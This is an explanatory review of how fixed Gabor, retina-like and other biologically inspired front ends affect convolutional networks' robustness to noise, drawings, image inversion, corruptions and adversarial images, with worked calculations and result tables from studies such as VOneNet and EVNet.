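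The published code, *BioNet*, specifies 100 passes through the training photographs and five runs of every combination of front end and back end. Its four back ends are VGG-16, VGG-19, a ResNet and ALL-CNN, a small network that consists only of convolutions. Running the code in full therefore trains 100 networks (4 back ends × 5 front ends × 5 runs). All of them start without ImageNet training and receive the same grey images at the same size, which makes the comparison much fairer than the one in the predictive-pixel study.

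The enlargement matters for the noise results because an enlarged CIFAR-10 photograph contains almost nothing at the spatial frequencies that carry textures such as fur and gravel in an ordinary 224-pixel photograph. The finest stripes that a 32-pixel image can hold repeat every 2 pixels, and after a sevenfold enlargement they repeat every 14. The code enlarges images by Lanczos interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the original pixels and adds almost no finer detail.

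### Silhouettes, contours and line drawings in ten categories

The shape-only images make up CIFAR-10G, a test set that covers the ten CIFAR-10 categories: aeroplane, car, ship, truck, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse. *CIFAR-10G* (Evans, 2021) supplies the images at 224 × 224 pixels, so they need no enlargement. Each category has ten line drawings, ten silhouettes and ten contours, and every image also has an inverted copy with black and white swapped. This gives six sets of 100 images, or 600 in total, half of them inverted.

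A line drawing keeps some of the lines inside the object, such as a wheel arch or the edge of a wing. A contour keeps only the outer boundary, and a silhouette fills in the same kind of boundary. A small filter therefore covers a uniform area at most positions on a silhouette, while a contour forms a thin bar wherever it crosses the filter. A network could succeed on one style and fail on another, even though a person would see the same object in both.

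As evidence that these images are out-of-distribution, Evans and colleagues report that the images' brightness statistics differ from those of the training photographs. CIFAR-10 photographs have a mean brightness a little under 0.5 and a standard deviation of roughly 0.25. If a fraction $q$ of a black-and-white image is black, its mean brightness is $1-q$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. A line drawing that is 5% ink therefore has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.22, and a silhouette that fills 30% of the frame has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.46. Inverting an image changes its mean to $q$ but doesn't change its standard deviation.

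These figures show that the pixel values come from a different distribution, but they do little to explain why recognition might be hard. Brightening every photograph by 0.3 would also shift the mean a lot, and a network could correct for that by subtracting the average. A line drawing rescaled to the mean and standard deviation of a typical photograph would still have no fur, shading or background. The better argument that CIFAR-10G is out-of-distribution is that CIFAR-10 consists of photographs.

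### Noise, high-pass filtering and rotation

The benefit of the Gabor front end on corrupted photographs depended heavily on the type of corruption. Evans and colleagues found large gains over end-to-end networks under uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, but the Gabor networks did worse than end-to-end networks under high-pass filtering, which removes low spatial frequencies. Rotating the image made little difference to the comparison.

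The size of the filters goes a long way towards explaining the gains on noise. Take a Gabor filter with a round envelope, $\sigma = 8$ pixels and a wavelength of 24 pixels. Stripes that match the filter and swing by an amount $A$ above and below the average brightness produce a response of

$$A\sum g_{\text{env}}\cos^2 \approx A\,\pi\sigma^2 \approx 201A,$$

where $g_{\text{env}}$ is the filter's Gaussian envelope. Noise that is independent at each pixel, with standard deviation $s$, makes the response fluctuate by about

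$$s\sqrt{\textstyle\sum g_{\text{env}}^2\cos^2} \approx s\,\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 10s.$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about $20A/s$. For faint stripes with $A = 0.1$ and uniform noise with $w = 0.52$, which has $s = 0.3$, the ratio is 6.7. A 3 × 3 filter like those in the first layer of VGG-16 covers nine pixels, so its ratio can't exceed $\sqrt{9}\,A/s$, which is 1.0. At that noise level the Gabor filter still detects the stripes reliably, while the small filter hardly detects them.

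Salt-and-pepper noise adds a second difficulty, because it replaces pixel values instead of shifting them. If it replaces a fraction $p$ of the pixels, the average value of a pixel that started at $x$ becomes $(1-p)x + p/2$, so the picture's contrast is multiplied by $1-p$. The noise also gives a mid-grey pixel a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p}/2$. At $p = 0.5$, the stripes keep half their contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35. The Gabor filter's ratio falls to about 2.8 and the small filter's limit to 0.42.

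The later layers of an end-to-end network combine the responses of many small filters, so they could average noise away over areas larger than a 3 × 3 patch. But the network first sets negative responses to zero, which turns noise that would have cancelled out into a steady positive signal. Training on clean photographs also doesn't reward such averaging, because there is no noise to remove.

A fixed filter can remove noise more easily from the enlarged images than from detailed photographs. Noise drawn separately for each pixel of the enlarged image spreads over all spatial frequencies, while the picture occupies only those with periods of at least 14 pixels, which make up about $1/7^2$, or 2%, of the two-dimensional range. A suitable filter could therefore remove about 98% of the noise power and lose almost none of the picture. On a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph, the same filter would also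 remove fine detail, because that detail shares frequencies with the noise.

High-pass filtering has the opposite effect. When an image is blurred with a Gaussian of width 3 pixels and the result is subtracted from the original, stripes 4 pixels apart keep practically all their contrast. Stripes 14 pixels apart keep 60%, those 24 pixels apart keep 27%, and those 53 pixels apart keep 6%. A front end tuned to coarse stripes then receives little signal, whereas small learned filters can still respond to the remaining local contrast. This loss is a reason to doubt that Gabor filters make a network more robust in general. They make it rely on a different band of spatial frequencies, and it becomes more sensitive to damage in that band. People cope fairly well with both kinds of damage, probably because human vision uses many bands at once.

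The weak effect on rotation also makes sense. When an image turns by 45°, the edges that excited the vertical Gabor filters excite the diagonal ones instead. The bank covers many orientations, so all the information still gets through, but in different maps and at different positions. The trained layers have learned to recognize a horse's back as a long horizontal edge above four vertical ones, and the first layer doesn't help them recognize the same arrangement on its side.

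### The gains on shape-only images

Networks with fixed filters, particularly Gabor banks, were around 20 to 35 percentage points more accurate on the new test sets than networks trained end to end. The gain is in raw accuracy, so lower accuracy on clean images can't explain it.

Chance on each set is 10%. For a network that would otherwise have guessed at random, the gain would mean getting 30 to 45% of the images right, three to four and a half times the chance level. A fair comparison also has to allow for crude knowledge. Four of the ten categories are vehicles and six are animals. A network that could tell a vehicle from an animal, and nothing more, would guess correctly on a quarter of the vehicles and a sixth of the animals, which comes to

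$$0.4\times\tfrac14 + 0.6\times\tfrac16 = 0.20.$$

So telling straight-edged things from rounded ones adds 10 points. A gain of 20 to 35 points is too large to come from that alone, but a network could still achieve it by using a few prominent edges, rather than the whole outline, to separate an aeroplane from a ship.

The number of images limits how precisely one can read the gain. With 100 images, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/100}$, or 4.9 points. Two networks tested on the same images allow a somewhat better comparison, because only the images on which they disagree matter. Suppose that the Gabor network alone is right on 30 images and the end-to-end network alone on 10. The gain is 20 points and its standard error is

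$$\frac{\sqrt{(30+10)-(30-10)^2/100}}{100} = 0.06,$$

or 6 points. The 95% range then runs from about 8 to 32 points. A gain like this is very unlikely to be an accident, but its size is uncertain, and a difference of 5 points between two kinds of fixed filter could easily be one. Averaging over five training runs doesn't solve the problem. It evens out the luck of the starting weights, while all five networks still face the same 100 pictures. If the ten drawn frogs happen to be unusually froglike, every run benefits. The inverted copies don't add any new frogs either.

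*SketchTransfer* (2020) is a larger test with the same categories. It pairs labelled CIFAR-10 photographs with sketches from QuickDraw, a collection in which volunteers had 20 seconds to draw each object. It matches the categories by hand, so that "Car" and "Police Car" both count as cars, and it shows the sketches at 32 × 32 pixels. Its standard task is easier in one respect, because the training data include unlabelled sketches. A network with fixed filters could train on the photographs alone, which would repeat the Bristol test on many more drawings. The drawings are much rougher, though, and at 32 pixels a thin line may be only a pixel wide.

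Evans and colleagues also applied corruptions to the CIFAR-10G images themselves, in tests added for the revised version. These tests are informative because they remove cues that can survive noise in a photograph. A network might still recognise a frog in a noisy photograph by its broad patch, turned from green to grey, against a darker background, whereas a contour image contains only the boundary, which the noise directly obscures.

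### Why two stages can cope with inverted images

Swapping black and white in a line drawing leaves every boundary in place, so people have little trouble recognizing the inverted drawing, but networks often have difficulty. Those with a learned front end are trained on almost no negatives, and nothing requires them to treat a white line on black like a black line on white. In experiments by Evans and colleagues, the network whose front end had a difference-of-Gaussians (DoG) stage followed by a Gabor stage could still classify inverted drawings.

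Let $x$ be the image, with values from 0 to 1, so that the inverted image is $1-x$. Let $d$ be an on-centre DoG filter, which responds to a bright spot on a dark background, and let $-d$ be its off-centre counterpart. Let $[z]_+$ denote the step that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

1. The weights of $d$ sum to zero, so it ignores uniform brightness. Hence $d*(1-x) = -(d*x)$. Inversion has become a mere change of sign.
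2. The on-centre map is $[d*x]_+$ and the off-centre map is $[-d*x]_+$. Changing the sign of $d*x$ swaps the two maps and alters neither.
3. A Gabor filter $g$ that applies the same weights to both maps adds its two responses. The total is $g*\big([d*x]_+ + [-d*x]_+\big) = g*|d*x|$.
4. The absolute value is the same for $x$ and $1-x$, so every later layer receives the same numbers for both images.

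A single row of pixels is enough to check this. The row 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 represents a black line on white, and the on-centre filter has weights −0.25, 0.5, −0.25. The table gives the responses at the five positions where the filter fits.

| | Black line on white | White line on black |
|---|---|---|
| Response before the zeroing step | 0, 0.25, −0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0, −0.25, 0.5, −0.25, 0 |
| On-centre map | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 |
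| Off-centre map | 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0 |
| Sum of the two maps | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 |

The cancellation is exact only if the first stage contains matched filters of both signs and the second stage weights their maps equally. If the Gabor filter instead subtracted the off-centre map from the on-centre one, the result would be $g*(d*x)$, and inverting the image would change its sign. Networks also commonly pad images with zeros, which can spoil the match because the padding creates a visible frame around a white background but not around a black one.

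The other front ends don't have this property. Blurring an inverted image with a Gaussian gives the inverse of the blurred original, since $G*(1-x) = 1 - G*x$. With DoG filters alone, inversion swaps the on-centre and off-centre maps. Gabor filters alone do something similar. A filter with phase $\psi$ responds to the inverted image as one with phase $\psi+\pi$ responds to the original, so in a bank with both phases the same signals appear in different maps. The back end can compensate if it has learned to treat the two maps alike. It learns some of this from ordinary photographs, which may show a dark horse against pale sky or a pale horse against dark trees. But it has to learn the equivalence for each useful feature, whereas adding the maps together provides it for all of them before training starts.

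The two-stage design only partly matches the visual system. Freeman describes a proposal in which on-centre and off-centre cells converge on one cortical cell, giving it neighbouring regions of opposite preference and a receptive field shaped like a Gabor filter. Such a cell still responds best to one arrangement of light and dark. The response $g*|d*x|$ is closer to that of V1's complex cells, which respond to an edge whichever side is brighter. A network that has only such responses cannot distinguish a dark object on a light ground from the reverse. This probably does little harm with ten categories of animals and vehicles, but it could matter where brightness identifies the object.

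### From photographs to sketches in PACS

A more recent experiment, *Hard-wired visual filters for environment-agnostic object recognition* (Kang, Baek and Paik, 2024), used more drawings and a different back end, with fixed Gabor filters in the network's early layers. According to Freeman, the network in the version published in *Patterns* in 2026 was AlexNet, with its first layer replaced by Gabor filters that varied in orientation, spatial frequency and envelope. The experiment used PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches in seven categories, such as dog and elephant. After training on the photographs alone, the network recognised sketches well, while conventional networks did not.

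A weakness of the Bristol design is that switching from a learned first layer to fixed Gabor filters changes several things at once: the filters' shape, usually their size, and whether training can alter them. Two of the comparisons help with this. Kang and colleagues found that Gabor filters with the same starting shape and size did worse than the fixed ones when training could adjust them. Other kinds of fixed filter also did worse than the fixed Gabor filters. On PACS, at least, both the Gabor shape and the freezing contributed to the result.

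This fits with evidence that freezing filters has a different effect from using them as starting weights. *Gabor Filters as Initializers for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that starting the first layer from Gabor filters improves accuracy on several ordinary object-image datasets, whereas fixed Gabor filters lowered clean accuracy in the Bristol group's earlier work. If training makes the filters better for photographs but worse for sketches, it is presumably adapting them to something that sketches lack.

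To find out what the fixed layer changes, Kang and colleagues measured how varied its output is using principal components analysis, which finds the smallest number of independent directions that capture most of the variation in a set of responses. The Gabor layer needed about 6 directions on average and the conventional first layer about 9. Kang and colleagues argue that a simpler representation gives the network less opportunity to overfit the photographs. That is plausible, but the remaining directions must still separate the classes, such as dogs from elephants. A layer that gave the same output for every image would need no directions and would be useless for classification.

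Kang and colleagues also mapped the responses of a late layer in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places images close together when the network responds to them similarly. Conventional networks grouped the images by style, with photographs in one region and sketches in another, while the Gabor network grouped dogs with dogs and elephants with elephants across styles. Evans and colleagues report that fixed filters led to more structured internal representations. Both findings restate the better accuracy on sketches more than they explain it, since a network that labels photographed and sketched dogs correctly must at some point bring them together. Freeman notes that Kang and colleagues don't explain the difference, and suggests that the late layer may inherit it from the reduced overfitting in the first layer.

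Kang and colleagues also conclude that their filters lead the network to encode global shape and not local texture. They tested this by emphasising edges with a Frangi filter, which picks out line-like structures, and separately by cutting images into pieces and shuffling them, which was meant to leave texture without shape. Both networks lost accuracy on both kinds of image, but the Gabor network lost less than the other network on the edge-enhanced images and more on the shuffled ones.

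Freeman considers the shuffling a weak test of texture and would prefer images of bark, fur or cloth. Shuffling also creates long straight boundaries between mismatched pieces, and Gabor filters respond strongly to such boundaries. The Gabor network may have lost accuracy because of these false edges rather than because it doesn't use texture. The edge-enhanced images show that the network can use edges, but edges, like texture, are local, and correct edges in the wrong arrangement might work nearly as well.

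Freeman also justifies the choice of filters on theoretical grounds, arguing that Gabor functions can represent any image as precisely as one likes, so a Gabor layer can retain the essential information. That precision requires a sufficiently rich set of Gabor functions, but a first layer has only a limited number of filters at a few spatial frequencies, so it loses some of the image. A layer that kept everything would also keep the shortcuts, so the benefit on sketches must come at least partly from what the filters leave out.

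### Camera distance and hidden parts

Two small studies tested fixed filters on image changes other than noise or style. In *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026, first presented at a conference in 2024), Morita and Okuno considered robots that must learn to recognise particular objects on the spot, from a few images and with a small processor. They photographed objects from different camera positions, trained several convolutional networks on images taken at one distance, and tested them at others. Preprocessing the images with Gabor filters improved accuracy at the new distances and allowed the networks to be smaller.

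When the camera moves from one metre away to two, the object's image shrinks by half and the spatial frequency of every pattern on it doubles, a shift of one octave. The 24-pixel Gabor filter from the noise example responds well to stripes between 15 and 53 pixels apart, so it responds to a pattern that repeats every 40 pixels at one metre and every 20 at two. A filter tuned to one exact texture would stop responding after the move. The Gabor filter's tolerance may partly explain the improvement, although the outline also shrinks, and the later layers have to handle that.

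Evidence on partly hidden objects is more preliminary. *Enhancing CNNs robustness to occlusions with bioinspired filters for border completion* (2025) found that custom filters modelled on biological vision improved the performance of convolutional networks when something covered part of the image. The paper describes the work as a proof of concept and leaves other types of occlusion and other benchmark datasets to future work. Blurring can't recover the hidden stretch of boundary, because it isn't in the image. The filters have to link edges that line up on either side of the gap, as well as detect each edge.

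The positive results on drawings come from tests with seven or ten categories and fairly small training sets. The fixed front ends of Piper and colleagues brought no gain in plain accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, which has 1,000 categories, after training on ImageNet's more than a million photographs. The larger task may need the fine detail that a front end removes. The amount of training data could also matter. An architectural prior supplies information that a network would otherwise have to learn, so it should help more when there are few training images, as in the robot experiment, than when there are a million. Varying the number of categories and the number of training photographs separately, with the same front end, would show which accounts for the difference.

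## Networks that begin with a model of the primate visual system

In the Bristol group's predictive-pixel study, all the Gabor filters in a given network had the same wavelength, whereas V1 contains cells tuned to a wide range of scales. Dapello and colleagues used published measurements of cells in monkeys to build a front end with this range of scales, and trained the layers behind it on all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

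Dapello and colleagues first studied 30 existing networks. They measured how well each network's internal activity predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to 450 images. They also measured its accuracy under white-box adversarial attack, in which an attacker who knows every weight makes tiny changes to an image that are calculated to produce a wrong answer. Networks that predicted V1 better were also more accurate under attack, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without three networks whose training had included adversarial images. To test whether V1-like filters cause the robustness, Dapello and colleagues built such filters into networks and measured the effect.

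### VOneNet step by step

In the ResNet-50 version of VOneNet, a fixed front end called the VOneBlock replaces the first convolution and the normalisation, ReLU and pooling steps that follow it.

The block starts with 512 Gabor filters, each 25 × 25 pixels. For each filter, the program draws an orientation, a spatial frequency (the inverse of the wavelength) and the envelope's width and length, in cycles, from the distributions that physiologists have measured in V1. It draws the phase $\phi$ uniformly. The program sets the filters before training, and they stay fixed afterwards.

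Physiologists measure frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle, so the designer must decide how many degrees a picture covers. Dapello and colleagues chose 8 degrees, so one degree spans 28 pixels. Their filters' frequencies range from 0.5 to 5.6 cycles per degree, which correspond to wavelengths from 56 pixels down to 5. A 25-pixel filter covers less than half a cycle of the longest wave, but ResNet-50's own 7-pixel filters cover even less. Unlike the retina, the block doesn't compare red with green, because each filter takes input from only one of the three colour channels.

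Half the filters then imitate V1's simple cells and half its complex cells. A simple cell responds to an edge or bar in a particular position. The block models it by applying a Gabor filter $g_\phi$ to the image $x$ and setting negative responses to zero:

$$S=[g_\phi * x]_+.$$

A complex cell responds to the same orientation and scale but tolerates small shifts. Its model combines two filters a quarter of a cycle apart:

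$$C=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{(g_\phi * x)^2+(g_{\phi+\pi/2} * x)^2}.$$

If stripes that match the filters slide sideways by a phase $s$, the two filters respond with $A\cos s$ and $A\sin s$. The squares always add up to $A^2$, so the complex cell's response stays at $A/\sqrt2$, while the simple cell's varies between $A$ and 0. Squaring also removes the sign, so the complex half of the block, unlike the simple half, gives nearly the same output for a picture and its negative.

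The next step adds noise. The spikes that a V1 neuron fires in repeated viewings of one image vary in number, and the variance is about equal to the mean. The block copies this with

$$R'=R+\sqrt{R}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $R$ is the response and $\varepsilon$ a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It first scales the responses so that their average matches that of real neurons over 25 milliseconds, 0.324 spikes. At that level the standard deviation is 0.57, so a typical unit fluctuates by more than its own response. The average of 100 such units is much steadier, with a ratio of response to fluctuation of about 5.7. The noise stays on during training and testing, so the layers behind the block have to learn to pool many units. Dapello and colleagues used Gaussian noise in place of true spike counts because whole-number counts would have deprived the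 attacker of usable gradients and made the network look more robust than it is.

Finally, a trained layer compresses the 512 maps to the 64 that the rest of ResNet-50 takes as input, and training on ImageNet proceeds as usual. VOneNet therefore combines an architectural prior, in its filters, with noise during training, which is more like data augmentation except that it enters after the first filters instead of in the image.

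### An 18-point gain that is mostly adversarial

Dapello and colleagues report that VOneNet improves ResNet-50 by 18 percentage points on the average of its accuracy under adversarial attack and its accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C | Adversarial | Average of ImageNet-C and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% | 27.6% |
| VOneNet with ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% | 45.6% |

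Accuracy under attack rose by 34.7 points, and accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.2. Each counts for half of the overall score, so adversarial images account for more than 17 of the 18 points gained. The attacks are also very slight. In the weakest, no pixel changes by more than a quarter of a brightness step on a scale of 0 to 255. Resisting them is still an achievement. Accuracy fell to zero as the attacks grew stronger, which suggests that the noise wasn't merely hiding the gradients. But resistance to these attacks is little evidence that a network can recognise a noisy photograph or a silhouette.

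The 1.2-point gain on ImageNet-C is the net result of much larger changes in both directions. Accuracy rose by 16 points on pixelated images, 10 on frosted-glass blur and 5 to 7 on the three kinds of noise. It fell by 13.5 points on fog and 10 on reduced contrast, and by smaller amounts on snow and changed brightness.

The block's own noise may explain the losses on fog and low contrast. If an image loses three-quarters of its contrast, each response $R$ falls to $R/4$, but its fluctuation, $\sqrt{R}$, falls only by half, so the ratio of response to fluctuation halves. A network without internal noise avoids this loss. This is consistent with the fact that VOneNet recovered most of its loss on fog when trained without the noise.

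VOneNet's accuracy on clean images fell by 3.9 points, while the Bristol group's networks lost about 25 points on CIFAR-10 with fixed Gabor filters. The two experiments differ in image size, back end and many other respects. But VOneNet keeps colour and has filters of several wavelengths, so the comparison supports the view that the Bristol networks lost accuracy partly because they were limited to grey images and one scale.

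### EVNet adds a retina and thalamus

The retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, process an image before it reaches V1. VOneNet does not model this processing. EVNet, by Piper and colleagues, puts a fixed model of it in front of a slightly modified VOneBlock. The model has two pathways, named after the two main cell types in the relay. Three channels imitate P cells, which compare colours (red with green, green with red, and blue with yellow), and one imitates M cells, which do not distinguish colours. Each pathway has four stages.

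The first stage is light adaptation, which subtracts the average brightness of the image, $\bar x$, and divides by it:

$$x_{\text{LA}}=\frac{x-\bar x}{\bar x}.$$

If the lighting doubles, $x$ and $\bar x$ both double and the output stays the same, provided no pixel reaches the maximum. However, the division makes EVNet treat a shape-only image and its negative very differently at the start. In a black line drawing that is 5% ink, the average is 0.95, so the lines become −1 and the background 0.05. In the inverted drawing, the average is 0.05, so the white lines become 19 and the background −1. Standard preprocessing, which subtracts 0.5 and then divides by 0.5, gives −1 and 1 in both cases. Later stages of EVNet compress the extreme values. Piper and colleagues encountered the same problem in photographs with small bright regions on dark backgrounds, and it destabilised training in a version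 without the third stage.

The second stage applies difference-of-Gaussians filters. EVNet's images span 7 degrees at 32 pixels per degree, so the centre of the P cells' filters is a Gaussian blur with $\sigma$ of about 1.06 pixels. On its own, this blur preserves 92% of the contrast of stripes 16 pixels apart, 70% at 8 pixels and 25% at 4 pixels. It also reduces the standard deviation of independent pixel noise to roughly 27% of its original value. This stage can therefore remove considerable noise before the image reaches the Gabor filters.

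The third stage, contrast normalisation, divides each response by a measure of the contrast around it:

$$x_{\text{CN}}=\frac{x_{\text{DoG}}}{\left(c_{50}+\sqrt{x_{\text{DoG}}^2 * w_{\text{CN}}}\right)^{n}}.$$

Here $w_{\text{CN}}$ is a Gaussian that averages nearby squared responses, $c_{50}$ sets the contrast at which the division starts to matter, and $n$ sets its strength. A small $c_{50}$ makes the outputs for faint and strong edges more similar. Piper and colleagues use $c_{50}=0.19$ and $n=0.81$ for M cells and set both constants to 1.0 for P cells. If a response and its local contrast both drop from 0.4 to 0.2, the output drops to 70% of its earlier value in the M pathway and 58% in the P pathway, compared with 50% without normalisation. Normalisation therefore gives the three colour channels, which carry most of the information, little protection from low contrast.

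The last stage adds noise. EVNet splits the noise between this stage and the VOneBlock so that the total variance at the end still equals the mean response.

Piper and colleagues didn't choose these constants to improve classification. An automatic search adjusted them to match six properties of real cells, such as the radius of the centre and how strongly a large pattern suppresses the response. It minimised

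$$\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left[\log_2\frac{R_i}{\bar r_i}\right]^2,$$

where $R_i$ is the model's value and $\bar r_i$ the average in monkeys, so an error by a factor of two in either direction adds 1. The fit was very close for the P cells' centre (0.041 degrees against 0.042) but poor for the size of pattern that excites them most (a radius of 0.094 degrees against 0.236). Even a front end built from physiological data is only an approximation.

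### Gains on noise and losses on weather

Piper and colleagues trained all three networks themselves, each from three random starts. The middle column of the table gives results for their version of VOneNet, which has some finer filters than the original and is 1.2 points more accurate on clean images.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
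| ImageNet-C noise | 29.2% | 35.9% | 39.6% |
| ImageNet-C blur | 34.6% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet-C weather | 36.1% | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| ImageNet-C digital | 49.5% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | 51.2% | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| ImageNet-Drawing | 20.9% | 30.5% | 33.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.3% | 23.1% | 22.7% |

The average over all 15 corruptions rises from 38.8% to 40.4% with VOneNet and 41.9% with EVNet. These averages match the rows above only if "weather" means snow, frost and fog, and brightness changes count as digital. The losses on weather are therefore specific to these three corruptions, which veil the scene or cover parts of it.

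Unlike pixel noise, snowflakes, frost crystals and banks of fog are also many pixels wide, so their spatial frequencies are among those the front end is designed to pass. The blur that removes pixel noise leaves them almost unchanged.

Light adaptation can't be the main cause of EVNet's difficulty with fog, because a version without it did slightly worse on weather. It does, however, further reduce the contrast of foggy images. Blending a photograph of average brightness 0.45 half-and-half with white halves its contrast and raises the average to 0.725. Dividing by the new average then leaves only 31% of the contrast.

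An earlier version of EVNet didn't lose accuracy on weather corruptions. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories of 64-pixel images. With a ResNet-18 back end, accuracy rose on all 15 corruptions, including from 20.7% to 25.3% on fog and from 23.7% to 30.1% on snow, while clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 55.7%. Accuracy also rose on all 15 with a VGG-16 back end. This version had no internal noise, which again suggests that the noise contributed to the later losses. However, it also adapted to local rather than average brightness and was tested on much smaller images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

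In the same study, the VOneBlock shrinks a 64-pixel image less than the first block of an ordinary ResNet-18 does. Piper and colleagues adjusted the ordinary network to match, which alone raised its clean accuracy from 50.5% to 58.9%. Without the adjustment, the front end would have appeared to improve clean accuracy by several points, even though the gain would have come from shrinking the image less.

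Most of EVNet's overall gain, like VOneNet's, comes from adversarial images. Piper and colleagues report that EVNet beats ResNet-50 by 9.3 points on a score that averages results on adversarial images, ImageNet-C and five sets of cartoons, drawings and other renditions. The gains on the three parts are about 20, 3 and 5 points, respectively.

### Why Drawing improves and Sketch does not

EVNet's largest gain in the table is 13 points, on ImageNet-Drawing, yet it loses 0.6 points on ImageNet-Sketch. The loss is small, about twice the spread between training runs, but it recurs with other back ends.

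| Back end | Drawing, standard | Drawing, EVNet | Sketch, standard | Sketch, EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20.9% | 33.9% | 23.3% | 22.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 17.1% | 28.2% | 17.3% | 16.8% |
| CORnet-Z | 12.5% | 16.2% | 9.5% | 9.0% |

The most likely explanation is that ImageNet-Drawing pictures are photographs under a layer of simulated pencil strokes. The front end's blur weakens the narrow strokes but lets through the photograph's broad areas of light, shade and colour. The signal that reaches the trained layers is therefore closer to what the original photograph would have produced. If this explanation is right, the pencil effect is another corruption, and EVNet's gain on it should be grouped with its 10-point gain on noise.

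ImageNet-Sketch images are drawings rather than altered photographs, so removing fine detail from a drawn violin only blurs it. The drawing still lacks wood grain and shadows, and the violin's neck may be cartoonish. To recognise it, the trained layers need to have learned how a violin's parts are arranged, and nothing in the front end makes them learn this. They can still rely on texture, because the VOneBlock passes patterns with wavelengths as short as 4 or 5 pixels.

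The results on the other sets fit this reading. The gain is 5.9 points on ImageNet-Cartoon, which was also generated from photographs by software, and 2.7 points on ImageNet-R, which people made in many styles. The results across back ends fit it less well. CORnet-Z gained the most on noise, 13.6 points, but the least on ImageNet-Drawing. This small network recognises few of the drawings, so it may lack the capacity to use the cleaner signal.

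Blurring the ImageNet-Drawing pictures by a pixel or two before giving them to a standard ResNet-50 could test the explanation. If pencil strokes act as noise, the blur should recover part of the 13 points but have little effect on accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch.

By contrast, the sketch experiments of Evans and colleagues and of Kang and colleagues succeeded, using ten and seven categories respectively. The range of the filters may matter as well as the number of categories. A bank of coarse filters removes most texture, so the trained layers have to use larger structures. VOneNet and EVNet copy the whole range of V1, including fine filters, so their trained layers have less need to learn shape. If this is right, a front end that is more faithful to biology could be less useful for drawings.

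### A closer match to V1 does not guarantee robustness

The premise of this work is that networks become more robust as their early stages become more like V1. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), which adapts VOneNet to Tiny ImageNet, states a strong form of this premise in its title. But even if a match is necessary, it may not be sufficient. Dapello and colleagues found that VOneNet predicts the responses of V1 neurons about equally well with and without its noise, although the two versions differ greatly in their robustness to adversarial attack. EVNet's first stages resemble V1 more closely than VOneNet's in properties such as the size of the region that a cell responds to, but they predict the responses of individual neurons slightly less well (an explained variance of 0.364 against 0.375).

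*Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) tests this more directly. It adds several known features of V1 to a network one at a time, freezes the resulting representations, and trains only a final classification stage on Tiny ImageNet. Only one feature, a form of normalisation, raised average accuracy on corrupted images, from 27.8% to 28.3%. Its largest gain on any single corruption was 1.3 points, for pixelation. These results may underestimate the features' benefit, because nearly all the layers were frozen and couldn't adapt to them as VOneNet's back end does. Still, they give little reason to expect that adding more biological features will automatically make a network more robust.

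### Other built-in early stages

In *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, Cirincione and colleagues (2022) obtained better results by adding normalisation to VOneNet's V1 stage. The normalisation divides each unit's response by the combined activity of other units, much as EVNet's contrast normalisation does at an earlier stage. The network kept 99% of the standard network's clean accuracy and had an 18% relative gain on common corruptions, which would be an increase of only 4.5 percentage points for a network that gets 25% of corrupted images right.

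Push-pull inhibition is another feature of V1. A cell that light in a certain pattern excites (the push) also receives inhibition from the opposite pattern (the pull). Strisciuglio, Lopez-Antequera and Petkov (2020), in *Enhanced robustness of convolutional networks with a push–pull inhibition layer*, turned this into a layer whose response has the form

$$r=[k * x]_+-\alpha\,[-\tilde k * x]_+,$$

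where $k$ is a filter, $\tilde k$ an enlarged copy of it and $\alpha$ the strength of the inhibition. A clean edge of the right polarity excites the push filter and not the pull filter. Noise tends to excite both, and the subtraction then reduces the response. The enlargement is essential. With $\tilde k=k$ and $\alpha=1$, the two terms combine to give $k*x$, an ordinary filter response. EVNet uses this identity to skip the calculation altogether.

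The layer learns $k$ from the training images and derives $\tilde k$ from it, so it constrains the structure of the first stage without fixing the filters. It adds no weights, as the earlier *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* points out. Strisciuglio and colleagues tested it in ResNet and DenseNet networks trained on clean handwritten digits and CIFAR images. They report considerably better accuracy on corrupted versions of the images, with no loss on clean ones.

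#### Sparse contrast representations

In *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) changed the network's input but not the network itself. Their preprocessing optionally converts the colours to brightness or to opponent pairs such as red–green. It then blurs the image five times in succession, averages the five results and subtracts the average from the unblurred image. The resulting values are close to zero except near edges, and setting the smallest 60 to 70% of them to exactly zero made little difference to accuracy.

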